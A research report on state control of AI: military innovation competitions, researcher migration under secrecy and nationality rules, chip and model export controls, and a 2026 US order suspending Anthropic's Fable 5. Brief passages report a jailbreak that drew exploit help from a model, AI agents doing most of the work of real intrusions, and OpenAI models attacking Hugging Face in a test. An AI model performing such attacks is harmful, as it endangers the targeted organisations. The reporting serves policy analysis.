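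Winning a conventional competition had no positive effect on any of these outcomes. It seemed to make a company more likely to win further awards from the same programme, although the evidence for this is weaker. Policymakers already worried about "SBIR mills", companies that depend on the programme's awards and never sell a finished product.

The difference is surprising because the first open awards were smaller, at about $50,000 for three months' work compared with $150,000 for nine months. Howell and colleagues think open competitions work because companies know about useful technologies that officials have never heard of. A winner can also show investors that a very large customer may be interested. Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons and other military systems, got its first US government contract through an open competition in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in contracts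 by the end of 2023.

These estimates are uncertain. The margin of error on the contract result is wide, and a later contract counted even if it did not involve the technology in the original proposal. Most of the evidence comes from companies that scored near the cutoff, although results across the whole range of scores were similar.

### Different companies or a better competition?

Nearly 10 percent of applicants to the open competitions already had venture capital, compared with 2 percent in the conventional competitions, and more came from places like Silicon Valley. If open awards succeeded only because these companies could make better use of the money, the Air Force could have recruited them and kept specifying the products it wanted.

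Howell and colleagues give three reasons to think that the form of the competition mattered too. The results barely changed when they accounted for each company's age, size and type of technology. Within the conventional programme, awards did more to increase patenting when the topic was less specific. Among 507 companies that had applied to a conventional competition before trying an open one, winning an open award still raised the chance of a later defence contract by about 15 percentage points.

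The third test is the most persuasive because these companies were evidently willing to work to the Air Force's specifications. But the effect on their venture funding was no longer significant after adjusting for their characteristics, so the programme's success in this area may depend more on which companies apply.

These results support Adam Thierer's worry that officials will rule out ideas that would have worked, as the Air Force's detailed specifications seem to have done. But the remedy was a different kind of government programme, in which the Air Force still chose the winners and decided whether to buy anything from them. The form of state involvement can therefore matter as much as the amount, and a government may get more innovation if it lets applicants choose which problems to work on but still decides what to buy.

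### How far this applies to AI companies

Open competitions are promising for military AI because so much of the technology starts in civilian companies. Open awards had a larger advantage over conventional awards when Howell and colleagues excluded aerospace and defence firms. The advantage in the chance of a later defence contract rose from 9.4 to 16.4 percentage points.

The study applies better to small AI companies than to the developers of frontier models. A $50,000 award can help a start-up show that its software is useful to a pilot, but it would make no difference to OpenAI. The results also come from the first years of open competitions, and companies may still come to rely on open awards for income, as some did on conventional ones.

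None of the projects was classified, and the programme published summaries of the winning proposals, so the study cannot show whether open competitions would work as well if the winners had to keep their technology secret. The study also did not measure proliferation. It counts venture funding and patents as successes, but a company that uses them to build a civilian business may also spread its technology to foreign customers and competitors.

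A government could try to combine the two approaches by letting companies propose what they like and restricting only the few results that turn out to be dangerous. The wartime evidence suggests that it should then offer the restricted companies a contract along with the secrecy order, since firms with government research contracts showed no measurable loss. This inference is tentative because many of the wartime contractors were large companies, such as Bell Labs and General Electric, which might have coped with secrecy anyway. A start-up whose investors expect it to sell to the public might not accept the Pentagon as its only customer.

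## Surveys and migration data: whether control drives researchers away

The wartime secrecy orders restricted inventions, but critics of tight control are often more worried about people. They argue that good AI researchers can work almost anywhere and that controls will drive them away. This talent argument combines four claims:

- Researchers refuse to do military work.
- Nationality rules shut out foreign researchers who would be willing to do it.
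- Secrecy and security clearances make jobs unattractive.
- Researchers who leave take their knowledge abroad, so control causes the spread it was meant to stop.

These claims need separate evidence. An engineer who objects to weapons may move to another company nearby, which deprives the armed forces of an expert but does the country little harm. An engineer who cannot renew a visa may move to Beijing and use the same skills there.

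### Protests and resignations

In 2018 Google had an 18-month contract for Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) recounts that thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the work and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. Microsoft employees also protested that year against their company's bid for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract, but Microsoft kept bidding and won.

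The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic set off new protests in early 2026. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly 900 employees of the two companies signed an open letter. When Engadget published *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, the letter had just over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. The signatories wanted their employers to refuse to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, but they did not ask the companies to stop all work for the armed forces. The Decoder reports that more than 100 Google AI employees made similar demands in a letter to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist. Dean was among more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees who backed Anthropic in court.

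Google then agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". By early May, about 1,000 people had signed a letter against military use of the technology, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Google's parent company had more than 180,000 employees at the end of 2024, so that number was about half a percent of the workforce, though probably a larger share of the AI researchers.

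Very few people are known to have resigned. Nolan names only Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI and left over its Pentagon deal. A former Google employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers' bargaining power. Google had also closed many of the internal mailing lists that staff could use to organise.

The Pentagon didn't have to give up Project Maven in 2018, because Amazon and Microsoft took over Google's work on drone footage. Staff protests can change which company does military work without stopping the work. But the Pentagon will find it harder to replace a company if the protesters have skills that only one or two companies possess.

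Resignations don't capture every refusal, because people who object to military work may never apply for it. Aiken and colleagues asked whether concerns about working with the Pentagon had affected people's past decisions. The most common effects were on where they worked and which projects they took.

### What AI professionals say they would do

Aiken and colleagues, at Georgetown University's CSET, emailed about 4,000 AI professionals at American companies between March and May 2020. Only 160, or 4 percent, replied. Of the 140 who answered the main question, 38 percent felt positive about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding, nearly 40 percent were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative. Seven percent felt extremely negative.

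With so few replies, the results could be badly skewed. Aiken and colleagues tried removing references to defence from the invitation, which made no discernible difference to the response rate. That suggests the topic did not put people off, but those who replied may still have had different views from those who did not.

In the survey's experiment, each respondent read one of five descriptions of a Pentagon AI contract and said whether they would work on it. The figure in the last row is this report's calculation from the overall result of 64 percent.

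| Project | Respondents | Willing to work on it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting extreme weather for US disaster relief | 21 | 86% |
| The same, with US allies | 26 | 81% |
| Augmented-reality headsets for US soldiers | 19 | 42% |
| Headsets with US allies, or Pentagon office work | 52 | About 55% |

The difference between disaster relief and the battlefield is large enough to take seriously, even in such a small sample. The 42 percent figure is much less certain because it comes from eight people out of 19, and the true figure could easily be 20 points higher or lower. A headset is also a fairly mild example of military AI, and a weapon that chose its own targets would probably put off more people.

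Respondents also said what they would do if their employer bid for the contract. Across all the projects, 36 percent would express interest in working on it, 24 percent would do nothing and 20 percent would avoid it. The least popular options were resigning, protesting publicly and speaking out publicly. This fits what happened in 2026, when many people signed letters and few left.

RAND surveyed a larger group, 1,178 software engineers, between December 2020 and April 2021. ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* reports that at least a third of those from three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. Comparing the two surveys, CSET concludes that most tech professionals were willing to work on Pentagon projects. Both surveys predate ChatGPT and the Anthropic dispute, so opinion may have changed since.

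Reluctance to do military work matters much more for nationalisation than for export controls. When the Pentagon buys from companies, an engineer who dislikes a battlefield project can usually work on something else. If the government took over the company and put most of its staff on military projects, that engineer might have to leave.

### Secrecy and pay

The Georgetown survey provides only weak support for the claim that secrecy makes jobs unattractive. Respondents could choose from nine changes that might make them more willing to do Pentagon work. A majority chose funding limited to basic research, and just over 40 percent chose stronger commitments on safety or privacy. Fewer chose looser restrictions on publication.

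But these were company employees, and companies keep secrets too. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as the training code and dataset sizes of some of their largest models. People who already work under those rules may not mind a few more, but university researchers probably would, because their careers depend on publishing. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a university AI laboratory could come under military classification rules, which would limit what its members could publish and whom they could work with. They present this as a risk and do not estimate how many researchers would leave.

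Government work can also attract people, as the Manhattan Project did despite its strict secrecy. In the Georgetown survey, the most compelling reasons to work on a Pentagon project were interesting research and the chance to do good. Defence start-ups such as Anduril can offer both to people who believe in the mission.

Among respondents who already felt positive about Pentagon work, 40 percent said that a greater threat from foreign adversaries would make them more willing to do it, compared with 9 percent of those who felt negative. A government that declared an AI emergency might therefore attract more of the people who were already sympathetic but few of the others.

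Pay is probably a bigger problem for a state takeover than secrecy. BCG, a consultancy, reports that foreign AI workers in the United States earn about twice what competitors offer in countries such as Canada, France and Israel, before bonuses and stock options. A nationalised company that moved its staff to civil-service pay would lose much of that advantage. A company working under an ordinary defence contract keeps it because the company still sets salaries.

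### Foreign researchers and nationality rules

Nationality rules can exclude researchers who are willing to work on military AI, so their effect does not depend on researchers' opinions of the armed forces. How much they harm innovation depends on how many researchers they cover.

More than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad, according to a count by MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, cited in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). The paper gives no date for the count, but the figure matches MacroPolo's 2019 data, which sampled 675 researchers with papers at that year's NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that, of those working at American institutions, 31 percent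 had taken their first degree in the United States, 27 percent in China, and 11 percent each in India and Europe. "Trained abroad" therefore refers to a first degree, and many of these researchers later took a doctorate in America.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also say that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading AI companies were born abroad. They conclude that a ban on foreign nationals, such as the order of June 2026, locks most of these companies' engineers out of their own best models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the order applied inside the United States too. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because many people born abroad have become American citizens, and US export rules do not treat permanent residents as foreign persons. In the Georgetown survey, 81 percent of those who gave their citizenship were US citizens. The share of staff excluded by a ban must therefore be lower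 than the share born abroad, though it could still be large in a team that hires mainly recent foreign graduates.

Security clearances are usually stricter than export rules because generally only citizens can get one. Requiring clearances for a civilian AI project would exclude permanent residents as well, and many of the remaining staff would have to wait for background checks.

### The 89 percent fall in arrivals

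Stanford HAI says that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year. This appears to show that foreign researchers are already giving up on the country.

The data come from Zeki, a British company that has identified 658,000 people outside China who have contributed to AI research, datasets or new models. Stanford HAI illustrates the claim with a chart of net flow, meaning arrivals minus departures, rather than arrivals alone. Net flow can fall sharply even when arrivals don't. Suppose 1,000 researchers arrive and 764 leave, a net gain of 236. If arrivals stay the same and departures rise to 974, the net gain falls by 89 percent, to 26.

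The chart shows America's net gain at 26.0 in 2025, down from a peak of 324.6 in 2022. If the 89 percent drop "since 2017" refers to this series, the 2017 figure was about 236. That would mean the net gain rose by more than a third before it collapsed, a rise that the phrase "since 2017" leaves out. Any explanation based on a cause that began in 2017 or 2018 would have to account for the several years of growth that followed.

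Late reporting may exaggerate the collapse. Zeki relies on public career information, and people often update their profiles months after they move. When a profile is out of date, Zeki counts the person as still living at the last known location, according to the index's methodological appendix. The index will therefore miss some recent moves, which would tend to push the latest figures for every country towards zero. Zeki averages its figures over 12 months, but this doesn't account for moves that haven't been recorded yet.

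The fall is probably real all the same, since late updates would have to be extraordinarily common to account for all of it. Several explanations compete:

- Zeki itself blames cuts in federal science funding, less hiring by large technology companies, and foreign governments' efforts to build their own AI industries, according to Quinn.
- BCG says the decline began before the recent shifts in US policy, and attributes it to a general slowdown in hiring and less migration of skilled workers worldwide.
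- India's net loss of researchers used to be far larger than the 16.9 in Zeki's data for 2025. Fewer departures from India may account for much of America's smaller gain, and controls aimed at China are not an obvious reason for Indian engineers to stay at home.

None of these explanations involves secrecy or export controls. Visas may matter, but the figures don't separate their effect from the effects of funding and jobs. However, BCG's *Top Talent Tracker, Q2 2026* (2026) finds that the United States extended its lead in attracting highly skilled workers of all kinds.

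Nor can the 89 percent figure show whether controls are driving Chinese researchers home, because Zeki's data leave out talent in China.

### Chinese researchers who stayed, and those who never came

Sheehan and Zhuang have better evidence on that question. The 2019 NeurIPS sample included 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions. In 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions, 10 worked in China and 3 were elsewhere.

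Historically, about 90 percent of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate stayed long term, and older work by CSET found stay rates above 90 percent among Chinese students. With only 100 people, a three-point difference could easily be due to chance. If tension between the United States and China drove established AI researchers out, the effect was small.

The tension may have done more to discourage younger researchers from coming. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of NeurIPS authors who had taken their first degree in China rose from 29 percent to nearly half, while the share working at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a rough idea of how many Chinese-trained authors worked in China. For 2019 the result is 38 percent, very close to the 37 percent that Sheehan and Zhuang report. For 2022 it is nearly 60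 percent. (The calculation is this report's own, and ignores foreigners at Chinese institutions.)

American policy probably contributed to this big change over three years. From 2018, Chinese students faced new visa restrictions, long delays and talk of a complete ban. But the pandemic also closed borders in 2020, and Chinese companies and universities were becoming much better places to do AI research. Researchers who could do leading work in Beijing no longer had to move to California and work in a second language.

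### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. Prosecutors charged a number of academics, often for failing to disclose links to China rather than for spying. Many of the cases failed, and the department ended the programme in February 2022.

The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 faculty members of Chinese origin at American universities in the programme's last months. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had previously won federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to respond, and many who thought about leaving may not have left. But publication records showed a growing number of Chinese-origin scientists moving from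 American institutions to Chinese ones, a trend that had started before 2018.

The economist Ruixue Jia and colleagues followed more than 100,000 American life scientists as the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, investigated scientists' foreign ties from 2018. They compared scientists who had previously worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. After the investigations began, the first group's output fell relative to the second's, especially when the researchers accounted for the publications' impact. The investigations are a plausible cause, because anything that made foreign collaboration harder in general should have affected both groups. The pandemic may also explain part of the difference, because China kept its borders closed for longer than most countries.

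These studies show that suspicion can harm research even when most scientists stay. A biologist who avoids federal grants and drops a Chinese collaborator still counts as retained in migration statistics.

AI researchers may have been less exposed than biologists because they could move to American companies, which do not need federal grants if they pay for their own research. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 now work for American companies, and many of the group left universities during those six years. Investigations of academics may therefore have helped move AI talent from universities to companies, although high salaries would have done that anyway.

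### Knowledge that leaves with people

Only ten of the 100 researchers went to China, but they were unusually influential. Two founded start-ups, two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI in 2023. Some American start-ups now build products on Moonshot's Kimi models.

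Emigration can narrow a country's lead by slowing the leader's own pace (*g* in the simple model of a lead) and speeding up the rival's own work (*r*). Losing a few exceptional researchers could outweigh a high average retention rate.

But Yang's career does not show that control causes proliferation. Sheehan and Zhuang do not attribute the move to American restrictions, and a founder may have many reasons to start a company at home. The claim holds only if the control makes someone leave who would otherwise have stayed.

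Security controls drove Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, out of the United States. He had lived there since 1935 and had applied for citizenship. In 1950 officials withdrew his security clearance over alleged communist ties. They then kept him from leaving for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date, and let him go to China in 1955. He became a leader of the Chinese missile programme. China also had Soviet help and would probably have built missiles without him, but the United States had given it one of the world's best rocket scientists.

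Trusting foreign staff has also led to proliferation. Stricter checks might have stopped A. Q. Khan from stealing centrifuge designs, whereas the checks on Qian led to the transfer of missile expertise to China that they were supposed to prevent.

### Keeping researchers by force

China reportedly limits its researchers' travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported the next month that some employees of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, had to hand over their passports.

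Such limits can reduce emigration, at least for a while. They also make it less likely that a rival will recruit or question an expert abroad. But they make it hard to tell whether researchers stay because they are content, so low emigration from China is weak evidence that tight control doesn't drive people away.

Travel restrictions may mainly harm future recruitment. A Chinese researcher in California who is thinking about a job at home has to consider that it may be hard to leave again. Researchers who cannot travel also miss conferences and informal conversations, where people often discuss ideas long before publishing them. The United States would find it much harder to impose a general travel ban on AI experts, because its courts protect the freedom to travel and many of the experts are foreign citizens.

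### Which controls put talent at risk

Chip export controls are the least likely to drive researchers away, because they restrict what a company can sell and don't affect most researchers' work. A narrow rule against publishing one dangerous kind of model should also have little effect on recruitment, if the people who built it can publish their other work and move freely between projects.

Nationality rules put much more talent at risk. They exclude people directly and may lead foreign students to build their careers elsewhere. Broad investigations have a similar effect on people who have done nothing wrong. The evidence for this is good in university science but limited in AI companies, where most of the leading Chinese researchers have stayed.

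Nationalisation could combine several of these problems by putting reluctant staff on military projects, requiring citizenship for a clearance and cutting pay. The surveys don't measure how many people would leave, because their questions covered individual contracts at companies where respondents could otherwise keep working. They do suggest that the state could recruit willing staff much more easily for disaster relief or basic research than for building weapons.

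A government can reduce the damage by checking individuals instead of excluding whole nationalities. The Manhattan Project did this and employed Leo Szilard, who was Hungarian, but it also admitted the spy Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist whom the British had cleared.

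## Observed effects of controls on AI chips and models since 2022

Until June 2026, American controls on AI mainly restricted chips. The Commerce Department's first broad rule, in October 2022, required a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers by slowing the data exchange. It could sell both without a licence until October 2023, when the department changed the rule so that computing speed alone could trigger the requirement. Nvidia then offered China a much weaker chip, the H20.

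Policy became erratic in 2025. The Trump administration restricted sales of the H20 in April and allowed them again that summer. It later approved the more powerful H200 and put a 25 percent tariff on it, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Members of Congress objected in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Amo (2026), arguing that strict controls had left China unable to make the advanced chips its AI industry needed.

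Smuggling weakened the controls too. CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Still, the Commerce Department added no one to its export blacklist from October 2025 until at least July 2026, the longest gap since 2008 (S&P Global, 2026).

### The rule on model weights

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It limited chip sales to most of the world and, for the first time, required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would have to run continuously for about 116 days to reach that threshold.

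The rule exempted open-weight models, along with any closed model less powerful than the best open one. This spared American companies from restrictions on closed models when anyone could download a more powerful one. It also meant that a foreign company could loosen the American control by releasing a better open-weight model.

Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* advised companies to prepare for the AI Diffusion Rule because the law firm expected the new administration to keep much of it. Instead, the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule. Officials promised a replacement, but Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* could only list what it might contain. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026),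 the licence requirement for model weights still existed in June 2026, but officials did not enforce it. The rule therefore provides no evidence about whether controlling weights works.

### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It called for a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other partners got it. After a classified test of models' hacking abilities, the NSA would decide which ones the framework covered. The order said that nothing in this part of it authorised mandatory licensing.

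A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners who used it to find and fix software flaws. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

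Anthropic received the US government's letter on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required a licence to provide two of its models to any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, News Times (2026) reports. Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

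The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Some of them had helped create the models, Froman notes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. There were rumours that the researcher Andrej Karpathy could not use his own company's models, but he was exempt as a permanent resident, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*.

On 26 June the government let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and the exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Two weeks is probably too short to make many engineers leave, but foreign staff now know that an order can cut them off from their own work overnight.

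Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new filter. The filter blocks more than 99 percent of attempts to use the technique that had worried the government, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges.

### Disputed reasons

An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government acted after another company reported a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, and Anthropic declined to pause the release. In a letter, the commerce secretary cited a risk that military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Froman lists two other theories: that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without permission, and that the order continued Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau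 responsible for export controls, told Congress that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risk. He also said other departments had not reviewed it and were not required to.

According to Anthropic, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the exploit task to other models, and every one it tried could do it, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the order.

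Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two standards a government might apply. A model meets the first if it gives adversaries something they cannot get elsewhere, and the second if it has a dangerous ability, even if others have it too. If Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak did not meet the first standard, although Mythos 5 itself might have. The argument for the second is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread.

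The case for acting before better evidence is available is strong when a model's weights are about to be published. It is weaker when the model runs on the developer's own servers. Anthropic switched its model off within hours, so the government could have waited for better evidence with less risk. But a later shutdown could not have erased a user's knowledge of a software flaw already found with the model, or retrieved answers that a rival had collected for distillation.

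The order's legal basis is also doubtful. An expert cited in the Dawn report said the order was the first use of a power over emerging technologies granted by a 2018 law. Other specialists pointed out that customers use these models remotely while the weights stay in the United States, and that the export rules do not control remote access.

### Voluntary review or licensing?

On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, but objected to making such limits the long-term default (RANE, 2026). The government cleared a broad launch by 8 July.

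Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that such steps amount to licensing without an act of Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes an involuntary system of approval. A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But the same story reports that the administration had begun to decide which organisations got new models early, a choice that companies used to make themselves. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the framework. Few would risk staying out after what happened to Anthropic, so "licensing" is a fair description.

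The US government finished its framework for testing AI models in August but did not publish it, CBS News reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*. Large companies had seen it, but open-source developers mostly had not, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Small companies cannot easily plan releases to meet rules they have not seen.

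Besides the problem of secrecy, the US AI safety review leaves out open-weight models, according to クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026). It therefore covers only models that a company can still withdraw. To keep dangerous AI from armed groups, the review should give priority to open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

### How far open-weight models trail

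Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and later published its weights. Before the weights were published, the British and American governments' testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, measured the model's hacking skills. They reported the main results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| | Kimi K3 | Most capable US closed models |
|---|---|---|
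| Known browser flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in a simulated attack on a company network, out of 32 | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Attempts that completed the whole attack | 1 in 10 | 6 in 10 and 7 in 10 |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind, but ahead of the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, which reached step 11 on average. A human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole simulated attack. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported in March that no public model could complete a simulated attack on a company from start to finish. Four months later, Kimi K3, which anyone would soon be able to download, did so once.

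One success in ten attempts is a very rough measure, since the true rate could be below 1 percent or as high as about 45 percent. The simulated network also had no active defenders, was built with a route for the attacker, and gave the model initial access. The result of zero out of 41 is firmer, but all 41 flaws were in one piece of software, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser.

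The testers also turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, whereas ordinary customers get a more restricted version. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and anyone with the weights can remove safeguards. For a criminal, the practical gap may therefore be much smaller than the one in the table.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AISI, also estimates the gap between open and closed models in months, by comparing each open model's release date with that of the closed model that matched it. GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on short tasks and just under seven on simulated attacks. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

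The estimate of four to seven months applies only to the best open model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse in the simulated attack than a closed model that was seven months older and not a leader at hacking. But a full attempt with V4-Pro cost about $1.19, compared with $85 for the closed models of similar ability on short tasks. An attacker with little money could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one attempt with one of those closed models.

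AISI did not know whether open models would soon match the unusually large jump that closed models made in April 2026. Judging by Kimi K3, they had not done so by July. *The Decoder* hypothesizes that distillation explains why Chinese models do better on some tests than on others.

The June delays were short compared with the estimated lead of four to seven months. Fable 5 was offline for about 18 days, and GPT-5.6 waited 12 days for clearance. A routine 30-day wait would be more serious, because it would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead, at least for ordinary customers. It would slow foreign open-weight models only if their developers were learning from the delayed model.

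### Military use of open models

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some at the army's leading research institute, had adapted Meta's open-weight Llama model for military intelligence and decision-making. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce it against a foreign army that already had the weights. The researchers had used an early and fairly small version of Llama, and there was no sign that Chinese units relied on the adapted model.

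In 2025 Reuters found about a dozen Chinese military tenders that referred to DeepSeek. The state arms maker Norinco had unveiled a vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to carry out support missions autonomously. Tenders and unveilings are evidence of military interest, but much weaker evidence of how well the equipment works in combat.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that China's leading AI companies are civilian and have little or no connection with its armed forces. That separation hardly matters for open-weight models, because an army can download one without the developer's help. The same is partly true of chips. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reports that former American officials who opposed H20 sales accepted that the largest buyers were "nominally civilian" but expected the Chinese military to use the chips.

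Keeping a model closed does not prevent military misuse either. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding tool to attack about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic detected the campaign because it ran on the company's own servers. Developers of open models cannot monitor copies run elsewhere in this way.

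Open weights also help defenders. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test that went wrong in July 2026, and that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight them off.

### What chip controls cost American suppliers

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), by economists working with the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5 percent more than expected, a total loss of $130 billion in market value. Their profits, bank loans and employment also fell. Many cut ties with Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, but they did not find replacements in the United States or friendly countries.

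The study covers controls on Chinese companies in general, not just those on AI chips. Share prices also reflect the losses investors expect, and those expectations may be wrong. The Cairo Review puts the cost of the chip controls at hundreds of billions of dollars and warns that it will reduce research budgets, but it does not cite a study for the figure.

Judging by Nvidia's accounts, the damage to innovation seems to have been small so far. The company earned about $5.8 billion from China in the year to January 2023 and $17.1 billion two years later. China's share of its revenue fell from 21 to 13 percent because sales elsewhere grew faster. Over the same period, Nvidia raised its research spending from $7.3 billion to $12.9 billion. The sudden restriction of the H20 chip in April 2025 hurt more, costing the company $4.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. Nvidia might have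 spent more on research if it had been free to sell its best chips to China, but it was not short of money. A smaller supplier without a worldwide boom in demand could suffer much more.

### Did denial make China self-reliant?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that chip restrictions may have sped up the loss of America's lead by forcing China to build a cheaper, self-sufficient industry. They note that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening controls. But the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls. Chinese developers also benefited from better training methods and distillation, which don't depend on an embargo.

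DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that did well despite the controls. Chatham House credits its success to better memory management and artificial training data rather than access to the best chips. But DeepSeek still relied on American chips. It trained V3, the model behind its breakthrough, on about 2,000 Nvidia H800s, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023. Nvidia had slowed the H800's data exchange to satisfy the rules, and DeepSeek's engineers found clever ways to work around this. The controls may well have encouraged that work.

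China's leaders wanted their own chip industry long before 2022. The government set up a large investment fund for it in 2014 and made chips a priority of its industrial plan in 2015. The October 2022 rule therefore did not start the drive for self-reliance, but it gave Chinese companies a much stronger reason to buy domestic chips.

China's response when the United States relaxed the controls is the best evidence that they had changed Chinese behaviour. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Beijing discouraged its AI companies from buying the H200, although it was better than the Chinese chips they could get. Beijing apparently cared more about guaranteeing customers for its own manufacturers than about getting the best models as soon as possible, partly because Washington might change its policy again. As with Galileo, the wish for independence continued after the restriction was eased.

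China wants to stop depending on foreign AI chips, but the evidence suggests it still needs them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year. Kessler had a reason to present the controls as effective, but Liang did not. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. His view is less independent because Anthropic supports the chip controls and competes with DeepSeek.

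Evidence on Chinese companies in general points the same way. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) used patents to measure how far the two countries' technologies had separated. Greater separation was associated with more patenting by Chinese companies but lower productivity and market value. Most of the data predate the chip rules and the study doesn't prove causation, but the results fit the idea that a company cut off from foreign technology can invent more and still be worse off.

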